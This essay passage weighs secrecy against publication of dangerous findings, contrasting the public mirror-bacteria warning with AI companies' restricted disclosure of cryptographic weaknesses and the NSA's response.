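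Most defences need the cooperation of people who don't have access to secrets. A parliament is unlikely to vote money to counter a threat its members have never heard of, and the public may not accept a new vaccine or an airport search without knowing why it is needed. Officials can brief a few senior politicians in private, but those politicians then have to defend the spending without explaining it.

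Secrecy also excludes people who could help. Lewis and colleagues describe how Australian researchers accidentally made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The Australian government thought it safer to publish the work in 2001, because another laboratory might otherwise do the same thing to a more dangerous virus without realising what could happen. Some experts believed the paper was useful because it prompted work on drugs to treat smallpox, while others thought it could only endanger people. Lewis and colleagues don't settle the dispute, but they say the possible catastrophe was so large that publication needed a much stronger case than it did for the botulinum toxin.

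Withholding research can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through journals and noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one. His letter wasn't the only cause of the Soviet programme, since Stalin's spies had already reported on the British project.

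Rivals may also mistake secret defensive research for weapons work. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, and had set up a small plant to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government said the work was defensive. Some arms control experts thought it broke the treaty on biological weapons, or came very close, and that the United States would have complained if another country had done this work. A red team that builds or tests what it imagines can easily cause similar suspicion, which governments can reduce by telling other treaty members that the project exists.

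### Mirror bacteria: publish the warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, and published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article. Some of them had previously worked towards making mirror life. They thought nobody could make mirror bacteria for at least ten years. They wanted researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

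They published their warning instead of giving it only to governments and the main funders. The first people to make such bacteria would probably have been well-meaning scientists who were interested in the problem or hoped to develop new medicines. A private warning can't reach a student who hasn't yet chosen a subject, or a laboratory in a country that nobody thought to brief. Publishing also let other biologists look for mistakes in the argument while there was still plenty of time.

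Publishing the report also lets anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe read it. The long delay before anyone could act on it reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because the report will still be available when the technology is ready. Because 38 authors from different fields had to agree to publish, there was some protection against the unilateralist's curse, though they had worked on the report together, so their judgments weren't fully independent. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed which related work should continue, and those meetings could hardly have taken place if the warning had been secret.

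### Broken codes: publish the remedy

AI companies made a different choice about weaknesses in encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses didn't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers.

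The companies withheld the data, but by releasing the idea they told foreign intelligence agencies that some current encryption systems have weaknesses AI can find, and that the newer standards rest on different mathematics. This would have been hard to avoid, because thousands of organisations have to replace their encryption and need a reason to hurry. But an organisation such as a bank doesn't need to know how the attack works to install the new system.

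Anthropic had been more open about earlier discoveries. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in operation. On November 30 the company published its work on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum standards, after independent experts found that the work didn't break those standards in practice. The company seems to publish attacks unless they might threaten systems in use.

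Even the publication on November 30 caused alarm. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that Anthropic had shared its findings privately with several cryptographers that month. Shortly before the release, a website appeared for a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, listing eminent members and promising a statement. The group existed to give calm advice, but many people took its appearance as a sign of disaster. People may be more frightened by a hint after a period of silence than by a full account or no news at all.

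The warning about the other weaknesses was confusing as well. On December 2 the NSA called for an immediate speed-up in replacing encryption, but the same day it joined other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, but people who couldn't see the evidence had to guess how they fitted together. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. The price of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

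The government had also tried to limit the research itself. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that officials had been talking privately with the companies since the summer and had asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the results. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the government acted sensibly, but secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to check.

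The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published an essay that opposed slowing research, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepted that people who find a flaw in a working system should disclose it carefully, to allow time for a repair. But she argued that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research and attempts to break it, and that nobody can count on keeping a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her essay in support of continuing their research. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the essay discloses.

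Anthropic and OpenAI followed Goldwasser's advice only in part. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Blocking criminals makes sense, but university researchers look for such attacks to find weak systems before somebody exploits them. If the safeguards block researchers too, more of the testing will happen inside the companies and the government, with less of the open scrutiny that Goldwasser values.

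| | Mirror bacteria | Weaknesses in encryption |
|---|---|---|
| When someone might use the idea | At least ten years after the warning | Possibly soon, with enough computing power |
| What would protect people | Scientists and funders deciding not to start | Replacing the affected systems |
| Who needs to know the details | Anyone who might do, fund or regulate the work | Mainly the specialists who check the findings |
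| What the finders published | Their full argument | The existence of the weaknesses, and the remedy |

Both decisions seem reasonable given these differences. A ban on research that nobody is allowed to explain would be hard to keep, whereas computer users can install a replacement without knowing the flaw. But the secrecy in the second case may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so another well-equipped group could probably do the same. The worry about theft suggests officials know this. Delay is still useful if it lasts until the replacements are ready. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, but banks, hospitals and government offices with old equipment may take much longer.
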